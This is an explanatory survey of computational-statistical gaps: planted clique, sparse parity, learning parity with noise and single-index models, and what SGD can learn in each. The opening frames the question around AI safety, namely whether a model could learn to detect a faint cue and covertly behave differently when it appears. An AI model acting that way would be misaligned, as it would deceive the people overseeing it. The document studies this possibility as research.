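# Can gradient descent find hidden structure that complexity theory says is hard to find?

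## Planted problems and what it means for one to be hard

A planted problem is a task in which someone hides a pattern in otherwise random data and asks an algorithm to detect or recover it. Such tasks come from statistics and from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In many of them, the data contain enough information to reveal the pattern, but nobody knows a fast algorithm that finds it. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small corrections to a large set of numbers, and they often pick up patterns that nobody specified. Can gradient descent also find planted patterns that complexity theorists believe no fast algorithm can find? The answer matters for AI safety because some arguments for trusting a model assume that it could not have learned to detect a faint cue in its inputs and covertly behave differently whenever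 the cue appears.

### Detection, recovery and the two thresholds

Every planted problem has two ways of generating data, one that produces pure noise and one that produces noise with a pattern placed in it at random. Detection means deciding which of the two produced a given data set. Recovery means identifying the pattern or its location. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, counts detection as solved when the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss tends to zero as the problem grows.

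An algorithm that recovers the pattern can usually detect it too, because we can check whether what it returns is really there. But an algorithm that detects the pattern may not be able to recover it. For example, if a group of vertices in a network is somewhat more densely linked than the rest, the total number of links may be high enough to detect the group, even in cases where no known fast method can identify its members.

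The information threshold is the signal strength or amount of data below which no algorithm, however slow, can find the pattern. The computational threshold is the level below which researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can find it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the gap between the two thresholds, the pattern can be found in principle but, as far as anyone knows, not in polynomial time. *Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference* (Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues) describes cases in which efficient algorithms need orders of magnitude more data than the information threshold requires.

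Mathematicians can often prove where the information threshold lies, but they can prove only one side of the computational threshold, by giving an algorithm that works above it. The claim that no fast algorithm works below it is a conjecture. The theory also assumes that the algorithm's designer knows everything about how the data are generated, including the size and type of the pattern, except the outcome of the random draw. A network usually starts training with less information than this.

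### A clique among 10,000 vertices

The standard example is the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph of 10,000 vertices, in which a separate fair coin toss decides whether an edge joins each of the roughly 50 million pairs. Adding every missing edge among k randomly chosen vertices then makes them a clique, a group in which every vertex is connected to every other. The task is to find this group.

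Random graphs contain cliques by accident, and the largest accidental one has about 2 log₂ n vertices, where n is the number of vertices in the graph. For n = 10,000 this comes to roughly 27. A planted clique larger than that stands out as the only one of its size, and a much smaller one disappears among the accidental ones. (The formula describes very large graphs and overshoots a little here. Direct counting gives about a dozen accidental cliques of 21 vertices in a typical graph of this size, and at most about one chance in 400 of finding any with 22.)

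Even a group that stands out has to be found, and there are about 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 27 vertices from 10,000. Wein gives the running time of a search through all groups of about that size as n^O(log n). This is quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows with n, but only as fast as the logarithm of n. It is much faster than exponential time but still impractical for 10,000 vertices.

Fast methods need a clique of about √n vertices, which is 100 here, and counting edges shows why the square root appears. A random graph of this size with no planted clique has about 25 million edges, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. Planting a clique of 100 adds about 2,500 edges, since about half of the 4,950 pairs inside it already had one. That shifts the count by 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is only weak evidence of a clique. A clique of 300 shifts it by more than six standard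 deviations, while a clique of 27 adds about 175 edges, too few to detect this way. In general, the shift grows as k², where k is the size of the clique, and the standard deviation grows as n, so the two are comparable when k is near √n.

More refined methods lower the constant in front of √n. Kunisky and Mao (2026) review the progress in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*. In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov recovered cliques of 10√n vertices from an eigenvector of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table that records which pairs have an edge. A message-passing algorithm, in which vertices repeatedly exchange estimates of who belongs to the clique, later reached 0.61√n. Kunisky and Mao's own method, which counts small subgraphs, reaches 0.33√n. The figure of 100 is therefore a rough scale, not a sharp cutoff. These guarantees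 also concern graphs that grow without limit. Read literally at n = 10,000, the last one would mean 33 vertices, hardly above the information threshold. At a million vertices it would mean 332, compared with a threshold of 40, and the gap keeps widening as n grows.

A general way to lower the constant is to guess one vertex of the clique and keep only its neighbours. This removes about half of the vertices outside the clique but none of the other clique members, so the clique becomes larger relative to the graph. Each correct guess lowers the constant by a factor of √2, but finding it means trying many wrong ones. The running time stays polynomial for any fixed number of guesses. Reaching cliques whose size is a smaller power of n than the square root requires the number of guesses to grow with log n, which makes the running time quasi-polynomial again. Kunisky and Mao report that decades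 of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n. *Is the space complexity of planted clique recovery the same* (2020) notes that detection and recovery become feasible at the same scale, so detection is no easier in this problem.

### Typical instances and worst instances

Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, but that doesn't imply that finding a planted clique is hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that no fast algorithm works on every possible graph, assuming P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are nevertheless hard to solve. A planted problem concerns the average case, so an algorithm has to succeed only on most graphs drawn from one known distribution. For example, the planted clique with k = 1,000 and n = 10,000 is easy to find.

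A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore leave the planted clique question open. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow similarly argues in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P ≠ NP could be true while neural networks work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Conversely, a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm finds small planted cliques would also prove P ≠ NP, which is why nobody expects such a proof soon. Changes in worst-case theory also carry over poorly to planted clique. When AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, some lower bounds for worst-case clique lost their support, though this did not make them false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The planted clique conjecture has separate support.

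### What counts as evidence

Researchers cannot currently prove outright that a planted problem is hard, so they either show that it is hard if some standard problem is hard, or prove that a particular family of algorithms fails to solve it. *Low-degree phase transitions for detecting a planted clique in sublinear time* (2024) describes both approaches. For questions about neural networks, the most important families are statistical query algorithms and low-degree tests.

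**Reductions.** A reduction is a fast procedure that turns instances of problem A into instances of problem B, so that any fast algorithm for B would also solve A. If A is hard, B is hard too. Reductions between planted problems are difficult to build because the procedure has to produce data with the right random distribution. Still, researchers have derived the hardness of many statistical tasks from planted clique, including sparse principal component analysis, the search for a direction of high variance that involves only a few of the variables. Wein calls this kind of result perhaps the "gold standard", because it requires belief in only one conjecture, in this case that planted clique is hard. A fast algorithm for planted clique would leave all the results derived from it without support. Bresler and colleagues also observe that the field is still far from being able to reduce between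 most pairs of hard inference problems. Other reductions start from worst-case lattice problems, on which much of modern cryptography relies.

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm can access data only by choosing a function of an example and receiving that function's average over the data distribution, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. An average over N real examples has a random error of about 1/√N, so a tolerance of that size roughly imitates having N examples. Lower bounds for SQ algorithms rest on a counting argument. Suppose that the pattern could be any one of a huge number of candidates, and that only a few of them would make the answer to any given query noticeably different from the answer on pure noise. An opponent can then answer every query as if the data were noise, and each answer rules out only those few candidates. The algorithm must therefore ask an enormous number of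 queries or demand a very small tolerance.

An SQ lower bound proves, without any unproved assumption, that a whole class of methods fails. It doesn't cover methods that inspect examples one by one. It also doesn't measure running time, since an SQ algorithm may do unlimited computation between queries, and Wein notes that some problems are easy in this model although researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. The model can also overstate difficulty. For certain planted constraint problems, SQ algorithms need quadratically more constraints than the best known fast algorithms. Finally, the model requires independent examples, which a single graph doesn't provide. To apply it to cliques, researchers use a two-sided variant of the problem, where it gives the expected threshold near √n.

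**Failure of low-degree tests.** A low-degree test computes a polynomial in the data and compares the result with a cutoff. In a graph, if each possible edge is a variable equal to 0 or 1, the edge count has degree 1 and the triangle count has degree 3. A test succeeds when the polynomial's average value with the pattern present differs from its average without it by much more than the standard deviation in either case.

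Triangles illustrate why higher-degree polynomials don't help detect a small clique. Suppose we score each pair of vertices +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing edge, multiply the three scores around every triangle, and add up the products. In pure noise the products tend to cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of order n^(3/2). A planted clique of k vertices adds a total of order k³, so the ratio of signal to noise is of order (k/√n)³. For a similar pattern on v vertices, the ratio is of order (k/√n)^v, which shrinks as the pattern grows if k is well below √n. The full theorem, as Wein states it, covers every polynomial up to a degree of nearly (log n)². None of them separates graphs with a planted clique from those without one, even weakly, when the clique has size n^a with a below 1/2. Counting edges is enough when a is above 1/2.

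The link between degree and running time is a hypothesis. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) states it informally, treating polynomials of degree about log n as a proxy for all polynomial-time algorithms. The hypothesis uses log n because methods based on eigenvectors can usually be carried out by multiplying a matrix by itself about log n times, which is a polynomial of about that degree, and because many of the best known algorithms for planted problems fit within the same limit. Wein lists dozens of problems where the prediction agrees with the best known algorithms. He also reports that the most precise general form of the hypothesis stood for about seven years before a counterexample refuted it.

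Neither kind of lower bound applies to certain algebraic algorithms. Suppose that n bits are secret, and that each observation gives three of their positions and whether the sum of those three bits is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, detects the hidden solution once there are clearly more than n observations. Low-degree tests need about n^(3/2), and the SQ model doesn't capture elimination either. If a small fraction of the observations is wrong, elimination fails, and researchers believe that the n^(3/2) barrier then holds. Failed tests are therefore better evidence of hardness in noisy problems. Planted clique is an awkward case because every edge inside the clique is present, so the clique itself contains no noise. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) concludes that the failure of low-degree tests gives no principled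 reason to believe planted clique is hard, though the paper offers no reason to expect an algebraic attack.

Wein reports that, under reasonable assumptions, the standard methods for proving SQ bounds and low-degree bounds are equivalent, so a researcher who has one bound can often get the other with little extra work. Agreement between the two frameworks is therefore weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

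### Training as a series of averages

A neural network is a function f_w(x) that computes an output from an input x using a long list of adjustable numbers w, called weights. Training needs a loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct label y; a common choice is half the squared difference. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Moving every weight a small distance against its gradient reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step, each time estimating the gradient from a few examples, called a batch, instead of from all the data. Online training draws a fresh batch at every step and uses each example once, while multi-pass training reuses the same examples many times, as is usual when data are limited.

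The gradient for any one weight is the average over examples of a function of x and y that depends on the current weights, so computing it amounts to making a statistical query. A step of SGD with a batch of B examples estimates one such average per weight, with a random error of about 1/√B times the function's spread. If the planted pattern changes the average by one millionth of that spread, detecting it in a single step takes a batch of around 10¹² examples. With smaller batches, the signal has to build up over many steps while the noise cancels.

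Squared loss narrows the queries further. Writing ∂f for the rate at which the output changes with one weight, the gradient for that weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_w(x)-y)\,\partial f_w(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f_w(x)\,\partial f_w(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\partial f_w(x)\big].$$

The first term on the right depends only on the network and the distribution of the inputs, not on the label. It is close to zero at the start of training if the network's outputs are close to zero then. All the information about the label comes from the second term, which is the correlation between y and a function of x. A query for such a correlation is called a correlational query, a weaker kind of statistical query. As long as each step uses fresh data, gradient descent therefore has access to the label only through these correlations, in later steps as well as the first ones.

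The restriction can hide a pattern completely. Suppose the label y is the first coordinate of x multiplied by a random sign. The sign averages out, so y has zero correlation with every function of x. But y² equals the square of the first coordinate, so a general statistical query about y² would reveal the connection. Training can also use non-linear functions of the label if the loss is changed, for example to the absolute error, whose gradient depends on y non-linearly. Repeating data can have the same effect even with squared loss. After one step on an example, the weights depend on its label, so when the example is used again, the network's output depends on y and the new gradient contains terms in y².

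An SQ lower bound therefore does not prove that SGD fails. Wein points out that authors commonly cite these bounds as ruling out gradient descent, when they mean that the standard analysis of gradient descent fits inside the SQ framework. The bounds allow for errors chosen by an opponent, while the errors in a real batch are random. Also, with very small batches, a gradient reflects individual examples and is no longer much like an average.

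### Matching, beating and refuting

Reports that a network "solved a hard problem" can mean three things. The most modest is that training matches the best known algorithm. Kunisky and Mao mention an example that doesn't involve a neural network. Gradient descent on a suitable objective finds planted cliques of some constant times √n vertices in polynomial time. A generic procedure therefore matches specialized algorithms, at least in how the clique size scales with n, but it does not change the computational threshold.

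A stronger result is that training beats a bound proved for a restricted class of algorithms. Suppose correlational query algorithms provably need n² examples for some task, and a network trained with repeated batches needs only about n. The theorem is still true, but the experiment or proof has shown that this form of training lies outside the class. That may matter a good deal to anyone who relied on the bound to predict what a network would learn. It doesn't necessarily show anything new about the problem, since another fast algorithm may already have been available.

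Refuting a hardness conjecture takes much more. The method has to run in polynomial time, work below the computational threshold on the distribution the conjecture describes, and keep working as the problem grows. A network that found cliques of 70 vertices among 10,000 would not qualify, because message passing already has a guarantee for cliques of 0.61√n vertices, which is 61 at this size. A serious candidate might find cliques of n^0.4 vertices, which means 40 among 10,000, 251 among a million and 1,585 among a hundred million, with computing time that grows as a fixed power of n. Results at one size cannot establish either that a method scales this way or that the problem is hard. No such method has appeared for planted clique. Kunisky and Mao, writing in September 2026, know of no polynomial-time algorithm below the √n scale, and the problem does not appear in any heading of the *OpenAI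 Math Collection* (2026), an October catalogue of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields.

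## Finding a few relevant bits among many: sparse parity

Neural networks usually train on labelled examples, which the planted clique problem lacks. The standard planted problem with labels is sparse parity. Each example consists of n independent bits x₁, …, xₙ, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a label y, which is the product of k of those bits. The learner has to find out which k bits determine the label. If the secret set is {2, 5, 9}, then y = x₂x₅x₉, and the label is −1 exactly when an odd number of those three bits are −1.

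With n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits and 15,890,700 possible sets of six, but few examples are needed to identify the right one. A wrong set predicts each label correctly with probability one half, so each new example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 34 examples, the expected number of wrong sets of six that still fit the data is below 0.001. The information threshold, the number of examples needed to identify the right set, therefore grows only like k log n.

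The obvious way to use these examples is to try all of the roughly n^k sets. For any fixed k this takes polynomial time, so a gap in the strict sense exists only when k grows with n. The problem is hard in practice because k is in the exponent, and most of the research is about whether a method can remove it from there.

### Why a nearly correct guess gives no clue

Suppose the true set is {1, 2, 3} and a learner guesses {1, 2, 4}. Multiplying the guess's prediction by the label gives x₁x₂x₄ · x₁x₂x₃ = x₃x₄, because the square of any bit is 1. This product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the guess is right on half of all examples, just like the guess {7, 8, 9}, which contains no relevant bits. The same is true of any guess other than the true set. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) write in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner that relies on correlations cannot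 tell which of its guessed bits are correct, or how many, until it has the whole set.

A statistical query can do more than test one set at a time, since it may measure the correlation of the label with any function q(x) whose values lie between −1 and 1. But different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so they behave like perpendicular directions, and the squares of q's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. No more than 1/τ² of the sets can then have a correlation of τ or larger with q. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this as the intuition behind the lower bound. By the usual counting argument for SQ bounds, a learner that makes T queries with tolerance τ therefore needs, up to a constant,

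$$\frac{T}{\tau^2}\;\ge\;\binom{n}{k},$$

which is of order n^k for fixed k. With n = 50 and a tolerance of 0.1, this means about 196 queries for k = 3 and almost 160,000 for k = 6.

For parity, correlational queries are as powerful as general ones, which can use the label non-linearly. This is because y is always +1 or −1, so any function of x and y can be written as f(x) + y·g(x).

The same count also limits the networks themselves. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) converts it into a minimum for a network's effective width, which counts neurons only to the extent that they respond differently from one another. Below that minimum, at limited gradient precision, different secret sets all produce the same sequence of zero gradients, so training cannot progress. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives a broader consequence.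 Networks of width proportional to n can represent every parity, including those on a large share of the bits, so gradient descent on the full data distribution cannot learn everything such networks can represent in polynomially many steps. This worst-case result guarantees that some targets are hard, but most may be easy, and it doesn't cover SGD.

### Training on small instances

Barak and colleagues trained ordinary networks on sparse parity to see how close they would come to the n^k limit. They tried 15 configurations of two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with oscillating response functions, and networks that multiply several linear functions together. They varied n (10, 20 or 30), k (2, 3 or 4), the batch size (1 to 1,024), the loss function (three options) and the random starting weights (three kinds). For every combination, SGD found the secret set in at least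 5 of 25 runs with at least one learning rate. Successful runs took at most 100,000 steps. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also succeeded, but they needed batches of at least 16 examples and a different optimizer.

These problems are small. With n = 30 and k = 4, a computer can try all 27,405 candidate sets in an instant. The experiments are interesting because nothing in the networks was designed to look for a small set of bits, yet the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, as the SQ bound would suggest, rather than exponentially in n.

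In nearly all configurations, the error stayed at chance level for most of the run and then dropped abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the explanation that SGD finds the answer by random search. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when the training examples differed. If each neuron were searching at random, widening the network would speed up the search in proportion, but the convergence time levelled off as the width increased.

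With a constant learning rate, the scaling exponent also got worse on larger instances. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift from their starting point before enough evidence has accumulated, which changes the gradient being estimated. Their experiments therefore show near-optimal scaling only over a limited range of sizes.

### The signal behind the flat curve

SGD picks up a small difference between the gradients of relevant and irrelevant weights. This difference appears even in a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If all the weights start at 1 and the loss rewards correlation between the output and the label, the average gradient for weight i has the size of the correlation between y·xᵢ and the event that more than half of the bits are +1. If bit i belongs to the secret set, multiplying by xᵢ cancels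 one factor in the label and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with shorter products, so the relevant weights have larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

For n = 51 and k = 4, the exact formula for majority votes gives a gradient of about 0.0011 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. A single example contributes random noise of about 0.7. Averaging over roughly 380,000 examples reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and it takes several million for the four relevant weights to stand out clearly from the other 47. There are 249,900 possible sets of four, so at this size finding the relevant weights from the gradient requires more examples than there are candidate sets. In general, the gap between the relevant and irrelevant gradients is of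 order n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed is of order n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors.

Small-batch training accumulates the same signal over many steps. Each relevant weight makes a random walk with a slight drift. The movement due to drift grows in proportion to the number of steps t, while the random part grows only as √t. Barak and colleagues therefore tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose steadily during the plateau, and they could distinguish the rise from pure noise, even though the loss and accuracy showed no progress.

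The jump in accuracy is easiest to understand in a simplified network that they analysed exactly. It divides the input into k blocks, each containing one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum in each block and multiplies the sums. Suppose k = 3, each block has 101 bits, all weights start at 1, and training follows the exact average gradient. The irrelevant weights never move. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The three stay equal, so their shared value v grows at the rate v², which gives v = 1/(1 − t) in suitable units of time. In each block's sum, the relevant bit contributes a term of size v, while the 100 irrelevant bits contribute a random amount whose typical size is 10. At t = 0.5, v is 2 and the network is right about 50.2% of the time. At t = 0.9, v is 10 and the accuracy is 66%, and at t = 0.95 the accuracy is about 93%. The relevant weights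 grow continuously, but for most of the training time their growth barely changes the accuracy.

Error fell gradually, without the plateau, in very wide networks that were trained with large batches and whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power.

### Matching the statistical query limit

Barak and colleagues also proved that SGD on a two-layer ReLU network solves the problem with about 2^k neurons, ignoring smaller factors, but their proof requires on the order of n^(k+1) examples. The SQ bound suggests that about n^(k−1) could be enough, because each example supplies one measurement for each of a neuron's n weights, which gives about n^k measurements in total. For k = 2, Glasgow showed in 2023 that an ordinary ReLU network can learn from about n examples, which matches this estimate.

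*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) does this for general k up to about √n. The number of neurons is exponential in k but doesn't depend on n. The network is trained with sign SGD, which moves each weight by the same fixed amount in the direction that reduces the loss, but skips weights whose gradient is below a cutoff. All weights also shrink a little at each step. Each batch has about n^(k−1) examples and the number of steps grows like log n, so the total number of examples is also about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors.

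The neurons in this network compute the k-th power of a weighted sum. For k = 2, the identity (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂ shows how a difference of such powers yields a parity, and 2^k neurons with all combinations of signs do the same for larger k. With this activation, the average gradient at the start of training is k! in absolute value for a relevant weight and zero for an irrelevant one. But the noise in the gradient from one example grows as n^((k−1)/2). With n = 50 and k = 3, the signal is 6 and the noise is about 258, so averaging over about 1,850 examples reduces the noise to the size of the signal. The cutoff and the shrinkage then eliminate the irrelevant weights.

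This efficiency requires the designer to know k in advance and build it into the neurons. The output weights also stay fixed at random signs, and the loss measures only correlation. So the theorem shows that some gradient-based training reaches the SQ limit, but not that an off-the-shelf network does so at large n, where Barak and colleagues found worse scaling in their experiments.

Learning can need fewer than n^(k−1) examples if it uses more of other resources. Kou and colleagues list a result by Suzuki and colleagues that needs only about n examples, but the network's width and the number of training steps are both exponential in n. Reusing examples during training can also reduce the number needed. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, networks with 100 neurons sometimes learned the parity from far fewer than n^k examples, after memorising the training set and performing no better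 than chance on new inputs for a long time. The SQ limit is best read as a limit on the total amount of work, which can be divided with some freedom between data, width and time.

### Staircases and leaps

A parity gives no partial credit. Many other functions of a few hidden bits do, and for them the picture changes completely. Compare two labels that depend on the same three unknown bits:

$$y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = x_1x_2x_3 .$$

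In the sum, the label has a correlation of 1 with x₁ alone, so the gradient points clearly to the first bit. Once a neuron has a large weight on x₁, its response to the other bits depends on x₁, and the gradient for the second weight reflects the correlation between the label and x₁x₂, which is also 1. The term x₁x₂x₃ then reveals the third bit, so training only has to find one new bit at a time. With the product alone, the label has no correlation with any single bit or pair, so training has to find all three bits together, and the gradient for each relevant weight starts at order 1/n. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate about n steps for the sum and n² for the product, with one fresh example per step. For n = 100, that is 100 steps against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

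Theorists call the sum a staircase. Abbe and colleagues generalize it with a quantity called the leap. For a label written as a sum of products of bits, the leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product introduces, when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the products introduce one, two and four new bits, so the leap is 4. A parity of k bits has leap k. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD on ordinary fully connected networks needs about n^(leap−1) steps, or n steps if the leap is 1, for all but a negligible set of coefficients on the products. For labels that depend on six bits, this gives the following numbers.

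| Label | Leap | Steps of online SGD |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | about n⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | about n² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | about n |

Kernel methods, which combine a fixed set of features, need at least on the order of n⁶ examples in all three cases. Neural networks have an advantage because they can reuse what they have already found.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with inputs drawn from a bell curve and some restrictions on the weights. They also tested it on bits, without the layer-by-layer training or the weight restrictions. With n = 100 input bits and 300 neurons, they trained on x₁ plus the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 bits. The error fell in four drops separated by plateaus. Finding the first bit took roughly n steps, the next two groups took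 about n³ each, and the last took about n⁴. By the same formula, a parity of all 14 bits with no lower-order terms would need about n¹³ steps.

Lower bounds support the other half of the conjecture. Abbe and colleagues show that correlational query algorithms need about n^leap queries when the inputs are bits. Abbe and Boix-Adserà, in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, had already proved that gradient descent with noise added to the gradient can learn such functions efficiently only if they have a staircase structure. Their proof assumes that training treats all input positions alike, so a network that can learn one function can also learn every version of it with the positions shuffled. It could then learn a whole class of nearly uncorrelated functions, which the counting argument rules out.

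Other kinds of help can also get around the barrier. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) proves that SGD can learn a k-bit parity in about n steps when each input is a slightly altered copy of the previous one. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies networks that learn the product through intermediate steps.

### The method that training does not find

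Gaussian elimination solves noiseless parity quickly for any k. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, multiplying bits becomes adding them modulo 2. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the secret set and 0 otherwise. If only bits 2, 3 and 7 of an example are −1 and its label is −1, then s₂ + s₃ + s₇ is odd. Each example therefore gives a linear equation in the n unknowns. Gaussian elimination adds these equations to one another to cancel unknowns, until each remaining equation contains only one.

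For n = 50, a set of 60 random examples determines the secret with probability above 99.9%, and elimination takes on the order of n³ = 125,000 elementary operations. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) gives the general requirement as O(n) examples and polynomial time. Elimination doesn't use the fact that k is small, so it still needs more examples than the information threshold. According to *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015), the best known running time with only about k log n examples is n^(k/2), so the exponent again depends on k, even without noise.

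Elimination lies outside the SQ class because it combines individual examples exactly. SGD also uses individual examples, so it might in principle do something similar. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) cites a construction by Abbe and Sandon in which SGD learns parities on a highly artificial network. More generally, Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that SGD can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm if the starting weights are carefully chosen to provide memory and computation modules, which means the designer has put the algorithm into the network before training.

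Ordinary networks don't appear to learn elimination. Their training time rises steeply with k, while elimination takes the same time for every k. Barak and colleagues also trained networks on a 50-bit problem with k = 3 after flipping up to 49% of the labels at random. The networks still found the secret bits, but elimination would fail with such noisy labels. Flipping 49% of the labels leaves one fiftieth of the original correlation, so a method based on averages needs about 2,500 times as many examples but otherwise works as before.

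Less has been proved about unmodified SGD. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), fully connected networks of limited size are conjectured to need about n^(k−1) online steps, but this has been proved only under special assumptions such as added gradient noise. Barzilai and Shamir don't assume added noise. They show that when the gradient carries little signal, the first-layer weights behave like a random walk with no preferred direction and remain nearly unrelated to the target for a long time. Learning a product of p smooth functions, each depending on its own hidden direction, therefore takes at least about n^(p−1) steps, which has the same form as the rate conjectured for parity. However, their theorem applies to inputs that follow a bell curve, and it requires the network to be narrow compared with n and its gradients to be free of rare extreme values.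 The corresponding statement for unmodified SGD on bits is still unproved.

### Parity with noise

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the same problem with each label flipped independently with some probability η below one half. In its standard form, the secret set can be any subset of the n bits. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual hardness assumption that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a uniformly random secret with constant probability once n is large.

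Elimination fails on noisy labels because adding equations also adds their errors. If each label is flipped with probability η = 0.1, a sum of m equations is correct with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8^m. Solving for one unknown among 50 typically means adding about 25 equations, and the result is correct only 50.2% of the time. One could instead repeatedly draw 50 random examples and hope that none has a flipped label. About one draw in 194 succeeds, so LPN with 50 bits is easy. With 500 bits, the chance of success per draw is about 10⁻²³.

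The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm does better by arranging the additions so that each final equation is the sum of relatively few originals. Its running time is about 2^(n/log n), which is less than exponential but far from polynomial, and improving on this is an open problem. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports a widespread belief that LPN remains hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong.

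LPN also yields a hardness result for SGD that doesn't use statistical queries. Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider the sum of all n bits modulo 8, observed with some noise. Nothing about this function is secret. But a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights treats each input and its negative alike, so if SGD could learn the function, it could also learn it with the signs of an unknown subset of the inputs reversed. Finding that subset would solve LPN. So if LPN is hard, SGD on such a network cannot learn the sum in polynomial time.

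When the secret set has only k members, algorithms can beat exhaustive search, though not by much. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) gives a running time of about (n/k)^(ωk/3) for high noise, matching the best known. Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, meaning that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps. Since ω is below 2.4, the exponent in the running time is below 0.8k, compared with k for the training procedure of Kou and colleagues. Training on sparse parity reaches the SQ limit, at least with a network designed for the purpose, but no result so far shows a standard network beating that limit when the inputs are independent random bits and the label is the only feedback. Training is far less efficient than elimination when there is no noise, and modestly less efficient than the best specialized algorithm when there is. No known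 method solves noisy parities in polynomial time when k grows with n, however slowly.

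## Finding one hidden direction in high-dimensional data: single-index models

A parity label takes only two values, so transforming it gives a learner no new information. When labels take many values, a transformation can expose a hidden pattern, and gradient descent can apply such a transformation by reusing examples. This has allowed training to go below a limit that researchers had often cited as a barrier for SGD.

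The standard setting is the single-index model. Each input x consists of d independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is y = f(z), perhaps with some noise, where z = θ·x and f is called the link function. The learner has to find the direction θ, a vector of length 1. In a multi-index model, the label depends on a few hidden directions. For example, if the label is the product of the signs of x's projections onto those directions, the problem is a version of sparse parity for bell-curve inputs.

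About d examples are enough in principle to identify θ, but an exhaustive search would have to try exponentially many directions in d. Gradient descent starts from a random direction, whose overlap with θ (the cosine of the angle between them) is typically about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Unlike in parity, a partly correct guess helps, because the signal gets stronger as the overlap grows. But the signal near the starting point can be extremely weak, and how weak depends on the link function.

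### The information exponent

The information exponent is defined using Hermite polynomials, the first four of which are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. When z follows a bell curve, these polynomials are uncorrelated, and any link function with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The information exponent k is the lowest degree in this sum. It is 1 for the S-shaped function tanh z and 2 for z² − 1. It is 3 for z³ − 3z, despite the −3z term, because z³ is correlated with z and subtracting 3z removes that correlation.

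Suppose a neuron's weights have overlap m with θ. The correlation between the k-th Hermite polynomials of the neuron's projection and the true projection is proportional to m^k. The gradient depends on how fast this correlation changes with m, so its signal is proportional to m^(k−1). For the third Hermite polynomial and d = 1,000, the signal at the start is about m², or 1/1,000. A single example contributes noise of order 1 in the same direction, so it takes about a million examples to average the noise down to the size of the signal.

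Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. They proved that, up to logarithmic factors, online SGD succeeds with about d examples if k is 1 or 2 and about d^(k−1) if k is at least 3, and that it fails with substantially fewer. When k is at least 2, SGD uses nearly all the examples in the initial search, while the overlap is still negligible. After that, it needs only a number of examples proportional to d to finish.

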